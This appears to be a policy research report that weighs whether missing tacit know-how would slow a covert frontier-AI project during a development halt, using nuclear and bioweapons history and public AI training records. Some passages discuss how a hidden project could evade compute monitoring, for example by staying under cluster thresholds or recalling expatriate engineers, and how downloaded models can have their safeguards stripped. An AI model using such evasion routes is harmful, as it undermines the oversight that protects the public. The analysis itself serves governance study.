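In 1964 the American government tested the value of public knowledge by having three young physicists at Livermore try to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would be the next, or "nth", to get the bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the three had recently finished their doctorates and that the laboratory chose them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The laboratory wanted to know whether such people could produce a credible design that would give a small nation some influence abroad.

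By 1967 the participants had produced a bomb design. They had picked the more difficult of the two wartime approaches, partly because the other seemed too easy to impress anyone. They couldn't carry out explosive tests, so they described each experiment they wanted in writing, and experienced staff worked out what the result would have been. Weapons specialists at the laboratory then assessed the finished design by calculation. The participants later told journalists that an official had told them, without giving details, that a bomb built to their plans would have exploded with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

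These physicists learned to design a weapon in a few years without an apprenticeship, which counts against the view that design judgement passes only from master to apprentice. They did have some indirect help, however, because people who knew how weapons behave answered their written questions. A designer who gets a reliable result for every proposed experiment doesn't have to build apparatus, and avoids the kind of doubt that held up the sapphire measurements.

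Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test whether the same people could have obtained the material, shaped the parts accurately and made them work together. Those tasks were why the staff at Los Alamos had grown so large. The experiment is strong evidence that outsiders can produce a sound design on paper, but it provides little evidence about the skill needed to build the weapon. This is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, and they themselves mention students at Princeton and MIT who drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents.

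### Centrifuges and small teams

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, raised a more serious difficulty by studying machines that people had built. A gas centrifuge is a rapidly spinning cylinder that helps to separate the kind of uranium useful in weapons from the rest. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, counts 21 programmes. Kemp objected to the belief that, outside a few advanced industrial nations, a country's ability to make nuclear arms depends on what it can import. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help.

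The teams could also be small. Kemp writes that "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a plant to supply one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million in 2014 (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). By comparison, the workforce that built the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000. If Kemp is right, one of the most important steps towards a bomb requires neither foreign teachers nor a large organisation.

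Iran's centrifuge programme shows what learning without teachers can look like. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Alisa Carrigan (2007), a specialist in war studies, describes how Iranian centrifuges kept going out of balance and destroying themselves, although the engineers had the materials and plenty of written information. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin on them. Carrigan uses the story to show the importance of tacit knowledge, and an experienced colleague would certainly have told the technicians to wear gloves. But the Iranians solved the problem themselves. She estimates that they lost some centrifuges and probably weeks of work, which is a small loss for a government.

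Kemp and MacKenzie were writing about different tasks, so both could be right. A centrifuge plant consists of many copies of one machine, so its builders can break several, change one thing and try again, while bomb designers can seldom run a full test. This suggests that missing know-how is the greatest obstacle when each attempt is hard to make and a failure doesn't reveal its cause. A determined team can use trial and error in place of a teacher if it can easily make many attempts.

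Kemp concluded that governments should put more effort into reducing demand for nuclear weapons, through politics, culture and norms. MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought disarmament would need such political work, so they disagree with him more about how difficult the technology is than about policy.

### Where programmes found their experts

Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost always rely on their own citizens, rather than foreign recruits, for any significant part of the work. When thousands of Soviet weapons scientists faced unemployment after 1991, many officials feared that hostile states would hire them. According to Carrigan, no mass departure to those states took place, although many of the scientists moved to the West.

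They often send those citizens abroad first. South Africa sent postgraduates to foreign laboratories in the early 1960s, when the United States was encouraging peaceful nuclear research. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The training was in nuclear energy, but much of the experience was also useful for weapons. Carrigan complains that Western governments watched for scientists leaving Russia but paid little attention to those arriving, while Russia trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

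As an exception, Dennis cites a 2011 International Atomic Energy Agency report suggesting that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill. Still, Carrigan's pattern weakens the idea that a covert project must expose itself by recruiting. A state whose citizens already work in foreign AI companies could call some of them home. They would bring experience, and their return might look ordinary.

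Legal industries also teach related skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi name civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives research as sources of tacit knowledge for bomb designers. The overlap is far greater in AI, where people learn to train and repair models in thousands of ordinary jobs, some of which would stay legal under a halt.

### How later writers revised the thesis

Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a government's weapons programme but cannot stop it, and he calls it a "show slower". He expects a programme without this knowledge to fail more often in the early stages, spend more on trial and error, and take longer. The delay is valuable because it gives other governments time to notice and respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves held a similar view. They compared tacit knowledge to friction and thought that a slow effort to rebuild nuclear weapons might be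 discovered before it succeeded.

Dennis also points out that what counts as tacit changes over time. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually needed a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence. Today they can buy a sophisticated accelerator. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but it is now routine on commercial machines. A survey of what AI researchers cannot write down would also go out of date, as companies build those skills into software.

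After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, according to Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who had studied the Livermore laboratory, senior staff tried to train newcomers through simulated tests of weapons they could not explode. Even a new glue in an old weapon could alarm the designers. In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke treat the end of testing largely as a threat to the experts' standing. They argue that the laboratories worked to repair that standing by changing how designers demonstrate competence, with much more weight on simulation and laboratory experiments. If that is right, a community that loses its old way of learning may develop another rather than simply forget, and outsiders then have to decide whether to trust the expertise it claims.

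Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, focuses least on individual skill. He describes a weapons complex as a system of materials, competences, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. All of these need constant upkeep, and disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more of them decay. But he accepts that a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. Similarly, letting skills lapse during an AI halt could make a return to development slower and more conspicuous, but it could not guarantee that nobody would try.

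### Biological weapons

The know-how argument should hold well in biology, because living organisms vary and respond to small differences in handling. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), considers specialised knowledge the greatest obstacle to making biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned these weapons. When it moved production of one agent to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff had written procedures and help from people from older sites, but they still needed years to get satisfactory results because they had to adapt the procedures to the new plant.

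This case is striking because the transfer took place inside one state, with official backing and ample documents and money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that secrecy itself does damage, because a covert programme has to organise its staff to avoid detection, which often prevents them from learning from one another.

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel argues that American analysts assessing biological threats paid too much attention to the spread of materials and techniques and too little to the working conditions people need to use them.

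Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, was a much smaller organisation with money, some trained scientists and a strong desire for secrecy. Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). The group's attempts at biological weapons failed, but its chemical programme produced a nerve agent, which members released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing people both times. Danzig and colleagues found that the sect's rigid hierarchy made these programmes easy to start and fund but also led to poor decisions about how to run them. A leader whose followers do not contradict him can approve a project quickly but may learn too late that it isn't working.

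The chemists were just as isolated as the biologists, so isolation can't fully explain the biological failure. The tasks differed in difficulty, and the chemists may have been more able. A single sect is not enough evidence to separate these causes. The case does show that money and a few graduates do not guarantee success, and that a closed group can succeed at one dangerous technology while failing at another.

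### What carries over to AI

Weapons programmes are least like AI development when it comes to physical manufacture. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees explained that batches of material are never quite the same and that documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers were reviewing 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system to judge whether a scratch or nick in some component mattered. Code can be copied exactly, so someone who steals it gets every line, including details the developer never thought to mention, whereas Fuchs could pass on only what he knew and could describe. The thief may need time to understand the code and adapt it to different machines, but doesn't have to remake it by hand.

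Much AI research also gives quick feedback. A researcher can train a small model, see that a change has made it worse, and try something else the next day. In this respect the work is more like building centrifuges than testing bombs. AI researchers with a few chips can run their own experiments, whereas the Nth Country physicists needed other people to tell them what theirs would have shown. A capable isolated AI team would therefore probably rediscover a good deal by itself.

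The largest training runs, however, tie up expensive chips for so long that even a rich developer rarely repeats one just to learn why it went wrong, and results from small models may not hold at full size. Nuclear weapons designers had a similar problem during a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958. Over three years, as some senior staff left, the remaining designers trusted their computer programs more and more. When testing resumed, they found they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. A covert project that could run dozens of small experiments but only one large one might be overconfident in the same way, with no experienced outsider to warn it.

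A project short of chips also has less room for error. Early bomb designers could make their weapons big and inefficient, which left more margin for mistakes. A government with abundant computing power could similarly tolerate a wasteful training method. A hidden project probably couldn't, because every extra chip makes it easier to detect. It would therefore have to match the efficiency of leading developers, which is where their accumulated judgement is likely to help most.

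How much a spy could help depends on what knowledge is missing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that if progress comes mainly from making existing systems larger, stolen ideas about algorithms will matter less, because there may be no AI equivalent of the plutonium bomb design. Engineering details could still be valuable. The study considers "research taste", the ability to tell which problems are worth pursuing, much harder to steal. It relies on remarks by AI researchers, including Rohin Shah's report that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced doctoral students, who in turn have much better taste than beginners. Shah's report makes it likely that taste improves with experience, but it doesn't show how far the best researchers in one leading company are ahead of those in the next, which is the gap a covert project would need to close.

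The comparison also changes with the project's goal. A team trying to reproduce an existing model is like the Soviet bomb designers, who knew that an atomic bomb worked and roughly how. A team trying to build superintelligence would have no finished design to steal, so it would be more like the Manhattan Project, whose members, as Dennis notes, started with no tacit knowledge of bomb-building. They acquired it during the project, drawing on long experience in neighbouring fields, and finished sooner than any of the later programmes in the table. The project also had several thousand technical staff and the backing of the richest country in the world.

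An effort of that size is difficult to hide, and smaller ones have not always stayed hidden either. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe in their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that American intelligence followed South Africa's relatively small covert programme in some detail. But historians can only study secret programmes that somebody eventually discovered or admitted to, so any that remain unknown are missing from the record, whether they failed or succeeded.

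## What is published, secret and tacit in building a frontier AI model

Some AI developers publish their internal notes, a kind of record that historians of weapons programmes can rarely read. We can therefore check what an outsider with every document would learn, at least for models some way behind the frontier. This bears on the first premise of the know-how argument, that frontier capability needs know-how missing from published work.

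Ordinary technical reports are a poor guide to how models are built. The team that trained the small model SmolLM3 complains that such reports show only what worked, in Hugging Face's book-length account of the training, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024, publishes its discussions, code and failed experiments as well as its models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes Marin's purpose as finding and spreading the "process knowledge" needed to create frontier-level AI. The research institute AI2 also releases the training data, code and evaluations for its OLMo models.

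### Data and design

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text. The choice of text matters a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better model design. They took a publicly documented design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of design and dataset. Between the first year and the last, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also suspect that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

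Everything Patel and Han used is public, so a covert project could download it and get the same gains. The project would still lack any data that companies buy from brokers or produce themselves. The experiments were also small, using at most 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models because they have enough capacity to absorb poorer text.

Intuition is a bad guide to which data will improve a model. According to Hugging Face, scientific papers can make a small model worse because the writing is so specialised, even though they look like ideal training material. Data teams therefore test data by training a model on it, and much of what they know is a list of results, which their employer can keep secret and a thief can copy. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements look like things an automated researcher could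 find by testing. If so, those improvements probably did not depend on a rare skill.

Model design is even more open. Hugging Face tabulated the details of eight models from five developers, down to the learning rate (roughly, how far each training step changes the model). All are variations on the transformer, and newcomers openly copy one another. The Chinese developer Qwen started from Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3. Developers of closed models reveal much less. Developers still need judgement to decide which of the many published variations to test, because the variations interact and nobody can try them all.

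### Small experiments and forecasts

To test a change, developers train two small models that differ only in that change. Hugging Face's standard test trained a model with one billion parameters for about a day and a half on eight H100s. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. But the team ran over a hundred tests, which together used a good deal of machine time. The table converts the project's figures into the time that sixteen H100s would need, running continuously.

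| Work on SmolLM3 | Chip-hours used | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the main run | 69,120 | 180 days |
| Tests for later stages of training | 46,080 | 120 days |
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 | 720 days |
| Failed start and debugging | 46,080 | 120 days |
| Total | 437,760 | 1,140 days |

A hidden group could therefore repeat the whole project in a little over three years, and sooner if it trusted Hugging Face's results and skipped the tests. It would then have a three-billion-parameter model trained with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure quoted earlier for DeepSeek-R1.

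Hugging Face found that a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps a small model needs a longer test on something closer to the final model. Kimi's developers tested ideas for their trillion-parameter model on one with three billion parameters.

Part of this skill has become a formula. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before a run of 10^23 FLOP, and the final loss was lower. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a larger Marin run, with about 535 billion parameters, for which the team extrapolated the loss from four smaller runs. Anyone can now learn to make such forecasts. But they apply to a recipe the team has already chosen, and they don't show which untried recipe would do better.

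### Keeping a large run alive

In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips and released the engineers' logbook. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and that the team removed over 100 machines from the cluster. When the loss diverged, the engineers changed settings mid-run. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) similarly found that developers took turns on call to restart failed jobs by hand.

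Software has since taken over much of this work. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, and one failed chip stopped the entire job. The team kept four spare machines ready and restarted from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. In Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the Marin team calls recovery from lost machines "nearly automatic". *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) covers failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts for students in a course run by Argonne National Laboratory.

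These records come from runs on a few thousand chips at most. Patel and Han describe training on hundreds of thousands, and Hugging Face says that instabilities become more frequent with scale and that nobody fully understands them. Some faults also appear only late in a run. In Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the loss began to rise only once the learning rate had become very low. The largest developers have presumably met many problems that aren't in any public logbook. A covert project that stole their notes would learn about the problems they recorded, but it would still lack engineers who had dealt with them.

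### A failure at one trillion tokens

Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens using 384 chips. Within hours of launch, the training speed collapsed. The team traced part of the problem to shared storage that was dropping pieces of the dataset. The rest occurred because the program feeding text to the model slowed down when the planned run was long. They replaced that program with one that had worked for their previous model, SmolLM2, but then the loss became noisy. This reminded them of a shuffling bug from a few years earlier, and they found that the replacement program was reading long documents in order. They shuffled the text and started again.

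For two days the new run looked healthy in the logs, because the loss was falling and the scores were rising. At about one trillion tokens, the team compared the model with SmolLM2 checkpoints from the same point in training. The new model scored lower, even though it was nearly twice the size and had better data, so its scores had been rising too slowly.

The team had already tested almost every difference between the two projects. One exception was tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of a model between chips, which SmolLM2 had been too small to need. They trained a model of SmolLM2's size with the new setup, once with the split and once without, and the split version did consistently worse. This was because both halves drew their random starting values from the same seed, which correlated values that should have been independent. The fix took a few lines of code. The team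 found the bug within a day of noticing the low scores, abandoned a trillion tokens' worth of training, and began again. After that the run went smoothly apart from occasional restarts. The failed start and debugging used about a tenth of the project's computing time.

This fault is now easy to avoid because Hugging Face published the correction, and anyone who uses the corrected program benefits without having to know about it. A newcomer is less prepared for the next fault. The team says each training run brings new surprises, even for people who have trained a dozen models. They found this bug quickly because they had changed one thing at a time, a habit they teach in the book, and because they had SmolLM2 for comparison. They suggest that teams without an earlier model of their own ask the developers of an open model for checkpoints, though a covert project would prefer checkpoints that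 are already public.

Published knowledge could have helped sooner in another case. In 2025 the loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model began to jump during training. Marin had posted a graph of the run and received plenty of advice. Some people said the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. Mukherjee's *QK norm* lists what the team tried, including limiting the size of updates, skipping the bad steps, and changing the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters). According to Marin's retrospective, the problem was fixed by QK-Norm, an extra step that rescales certain numbers inside the model. The team got it by switching to the design of Qwen3, an open-weight model.

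The Marin team was free to consult anyone, but the people it asked disagreed, even though the fix, QK-Norm, was already in a published design. This counts slightly against the idea that an isolated project most lacks contact with experts, although people at closed companies may have known the answer and not shared it. Someone relying on published work today would probably include QK-Norm as a precaution, since Raschka, in *QK-Norm*, describes it as a popular way to stabilize training. He adds that the best public test doesn't separate its effect from that of another change made at the same time.

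Even the most candid records have gaps. Marin warns that it wrote its account of an earlier, smaller model after the run and may have got minor details wrong. Records also leave out habits that engineers don't know they have.

### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers show the model good answers, teach it which of two answers people prefer, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the core steps on a single machine in weeks, mostly by following the SmolLM3 recipe. This is encouraging for a small hidden group, but the work reproduced known steps on a small scale, and nobody claims the result was close to the frontier.

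This stage has become much more important. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. Beren thinks it began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks, which gave training something to reward. If so, a covert project could start from a strong open-weight model and skip the difficult early phase. It would still need many practice tasks and reliable ways to score them. Companies now pay specialised suppliers to make both.

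Evaluating a model well takes experience, even though anyone can download the standard tests. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next word is easier to guess, but it isn't necessarily more capable. Hugging Face dropped one standard test as too noisy, and found that models do badly on ordinary multiple-choice questions early in training, so small experiments need a different format. Marin discovered late in its 32-billion-parameter run that questions from a mathematics test had slipped into the training data. An isolated team can learn about such problems from the published accounts, but if it makes a new mistake, it has no outside users to tell it that a model with excellent scores is disappointing in practice.

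### The cost of inventing a method and the scale at which it pays

The rival view is that this know-how matters less than compute. The most useful evidence comes from two 2025 studies, which have different implications for a small group.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett identified them from published descriptions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. The transformer, for instance, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight pre-H100 chips. Some innovations need many chips but hardly any training. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model across chips, used hardware equal to about fifty H100s but a negligible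 number of operations.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett and Scher work at the same institute, which wants to restrict research as well as chips, and Barnett's result supports that policy.

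His figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work that each paper built on, later tests at full scale, post-training, and anything invented inside a closed company. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to economise, so a hidden group might manage with less. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number needed also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a limit of eight H100s would then rule out far more than half of innovations.

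An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer itself, gave a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate results.

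They next compared transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of language model, at a range of sizes. The gap widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. To see how this can happen, suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute. If the new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a smaller amount of compute, C′, then the saving, C/C′, is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). This saving is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows with the size of the run if β is larger.

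Extending these curves to 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data adds a factor of 3.7. Smaller changes bring the total to 3,360, and the two large items account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and small errors in α and β would change the answer considerably. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The experiments did not cover data or reinforcement learning.

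Barnett's figures suggest that eight people with one machine could have invented the transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest that most of its value appeared only on much larger machines. A small hidden group could therefore invent an equally important method without being able to benefit from it. The group might not even recognise the method's value, because a method that works well at scale can look unremarkable in a small test, or possibly worse than the one it replaces. Scher concludes that researchers who want to check such ideas will need more compute, which makes them easier to detect.

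But a small group can now use more compute than it once could. Sixteen H100s at their rated speed could perform 1.3 × 10^22 operations in about nine days. A group small enough to escape monitoring under the draft agreement could therefore work at the scale where, on these estimates, the transformer's advantage was already in the hundreds. It would miss only methods whose benefits appear at still larger scales, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found so many large-scale methods because they expected their compute to grow and looked for methods that would use it. A group that knew it would stay small would look for different methods, and might do better than the historical record suggests.

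A group that only wants to copy avoids most of this difficulty. The transformer and the better training rule are both public, and others have already paid for the experiments showing that they scale.

### Estimates of the "secret sauce"

Three MIT researchers tried to measure companies' private advantages directly in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). They collected scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then split each score statistically into parts explained by the model's training compute, its release period and its developer, plus an unexplained remainder. The release-period part reflects progress shared across the field. The developer part is the "secret sauce", meaning anything that makes one developer's models regularly better than expected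 from their compute.

Mertens and colleagues found that, relative to small developers' methods, DeepSeek's were equivalent to having 2.3 times as much compute and Microsoft's to having about 60 times as much. Shared progress over the period was equivalent to 7.5 times as much. At the frontier, however, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and they attribute 80–90% of performance there to scale. Between the best model at the start of the period (Llama 2 70B) and the best at the end (GPT-4.5), the growth in compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, and the difference between Meta's methods and OpenAI's contributed little.

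If that is right, a covert project should worry about chips first. But the estimates are least certain for the companies that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually publish the size of their models, so Mertens and colleagues took figures for large closed models from a website that estimates them. The main results hold without those models, but the estimate for OpenAI is very imprecise. Its coefficient implies an advantage of about ten times over small developers, with a range of 1.4 to about 80 times within one standard error. That is too imprecise to show whether OpenAI has a large private advantage or almost none.

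The developer effect also mixes secrets with tacit skill. Mertens and colleagues say it may include private datasets, fine-tuning methods, "engineering excellence" and the use of teacher models to train smaller ones. The calculation counts only the compute for a model's own training, so a small model that learned from a large one will look more efficient than it was. A developer's advantage is therefore at best an upper limit on its engineers' tacit knowledge. Within a single company, some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others. The company's secrets and staff can't have varied that much between models, so a good part of the spread must come from what each model was for, what its developers were trying out, and luck.

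A more basic problem is that know-how and compute aren't separate inputs. A company that gives an incompetent team 5,000 times more chips won't get 5,000 times more useful training. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, by preventing the failures that come with long runs and big clusters. The resulting gain counts as scale in the statistics, so the study probably understates know-how at the frontier, though nobody has measured by how much. The study also ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Including the ten reasoning models in the data made frontier progress look somewhat less dependent on scale.

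DeepSeek shows how much computing a skilled team can save. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or slightly worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. If they are roughly correct, know-how reduced the computing needed by a factor of eleven or more, and DeepSeek then published many of the methods. Its chief executive nevertheless said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips.

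### What high pay buys

AI companies pay a great deal for experienced researchers. They may be paying for tacit skill, a former employer's secrets, or unusual talent that nobody could acquire by practice, so high pay alone doesn't establish that some valuable knowledge exists only in people's heads.

The terms of the deals are a little more informative. *Why The AI Race Hinges On Elite Talent* (Chu, 2025), written by a lawyer whose firm advises on such deals, describes companies that buy a start-up mainly for its team, and others that license a start-up's technology and hire its key people in the same deal. A licence already gives the buyer access to the documents, so a company that still pays heavily for the people presumably expects them to contribute something that isn't in the documents. Buying a whole team also suggests that part of the value lies in how its members work together. But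 some deals may be structured this way for legal reasons, since a licence protects the buyer from lawsuits, and Chu notes that talent deals often fall outside the usual rules for mergers.

Companies also spread much of the pay over several years to keep people from leaving. Someone hired for a secret could share it in the first week, so the long schedule suggests that companies expect a lasting contribution. But an employer would have just as much reason to spread out the pay if it only wanted to keep people from leaving with its own secrets.

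High pay may result from expensive compute. Suppose a company spends a billion dollars a year on chips, and an experienced researcher saves 2% of it that an ordinary one would waste. She is worth $20 million a year more, even though the difference in skill is modest and a project without her would fall only slightly behind. So although high pay is good evidence that frontier companies find such people scarce, it is weak evidence of how long a determined group would take to build a frontier model without them.

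### How far the first premise holds

The premise mostly fails for a project content to trail the frontier. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, and the public datasets, programs and recipes make this believable. But Hugging Face promotes open models, and its own team had years of practice before SmolLM3, so its estimate may not apply to beginners. No published case shows a group without experienced members building a large model from documents alone. Still, the documents are far better than anything the builders of the TEA laser had, and most mistakes on a small run set a project back by days. The premise would be stronger for such projects if companies stopped publishing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers would then catch up more slowly, but would still gain ground in the long run if some progress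 remained shared.

The premise is more plausible for a project that wants to match the frontier. Little has been published about the largest clusters or about reinforcement learning at scale, which is probably where the leading companies have learned the most in the past two years. Every available estimate combines tacit knowledge with knowledge that is merely secret, so the share of each is unknown. Missing know-how would also be a serious problem for a hidden project because it can't safely buy more chips to make up for waste. If it had 100,000 H100-equivalents and used them a tenth as efficiently as the leaders do, it would get only as much effective compute as the leaders get from 10,000.

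Nobody has published how to build a model beyond the current frontier, because nobody knows yet. Every developer has to work it out, so what matters is how fast each can learn. Hugging Face calls training language models a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. A leading company can run many large experiments, whereas a covert project with limited chips may get one or two a year. Only a new paradigm that worked on small machines would remove most of the leading company's advantage.

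## How know-how reaches outsiders through hiring, copying and theft

An outside project can benefit from a leading developer's experience by hiring its engineers, using its published papers and weights, training on its models' outputs, or stealing from it. The fourth premise of the know-how argument is that copied models and independent reinvention do not easily replace contact with experts. Whether that is true depends on what the project wants to do. To use a capability, it only has to run a model that already has it. To reproduce the capability, it has to train its own model to the same level, and to advance it, it has to build something better than any existing model.

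Far more people can use an AI capability than can advance it. The broadest estimate of relevant researchers that Scher cites is tens of millions, because it includes every software engineer and everyone at an AI chip company. Most of them could probably learn to run a downloaded model, but few could improve on the best one.

### Open-weight models and their lag

A group that downloads an open-weight model can train it further and remove the safeguards that make it refuse requests. The developer can't see what the group does with the copy and can't take it back. This is the easiest route for a hidden project because many people download such models for ordinary reasons.

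The drawback is that the best open models trail the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026. They scored models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The day's lag was the time since that date.

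This standard is lenient toward open models. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Because each score is uncertain by several points, an open model can meet this standard even if its main score is slightly lower. When they required its main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

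The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than the measured one. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

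In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks. The table shows results from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The closed models are Anthropic's, except for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
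|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Sonnet 4.5 (V4-Pro did worse) | At least 7 months |

Each model had five attempts at each of seventy short tasks. The long test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months. But AISI warns that open models may not soon match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

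These figures compare release dates, so they don't measure how long it takes to copy a model. The developer of an open model usually began work long before the equivalent closed model came out, so a four-month gap between releases may follow a year or more of parallel effort. The figures also track whichever of many open developers is ahead at the time, and a single hidden group shouldn't expect to do as well as the best of them.

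The release of GLM-5.2 shows that Z.ai's engineers know how to build such a model, but others can't learn to build one just by downloading it. To find out whether outsiders can acquire that skill, we have to look at a developer that started behind.

### How DeepSeek caught up

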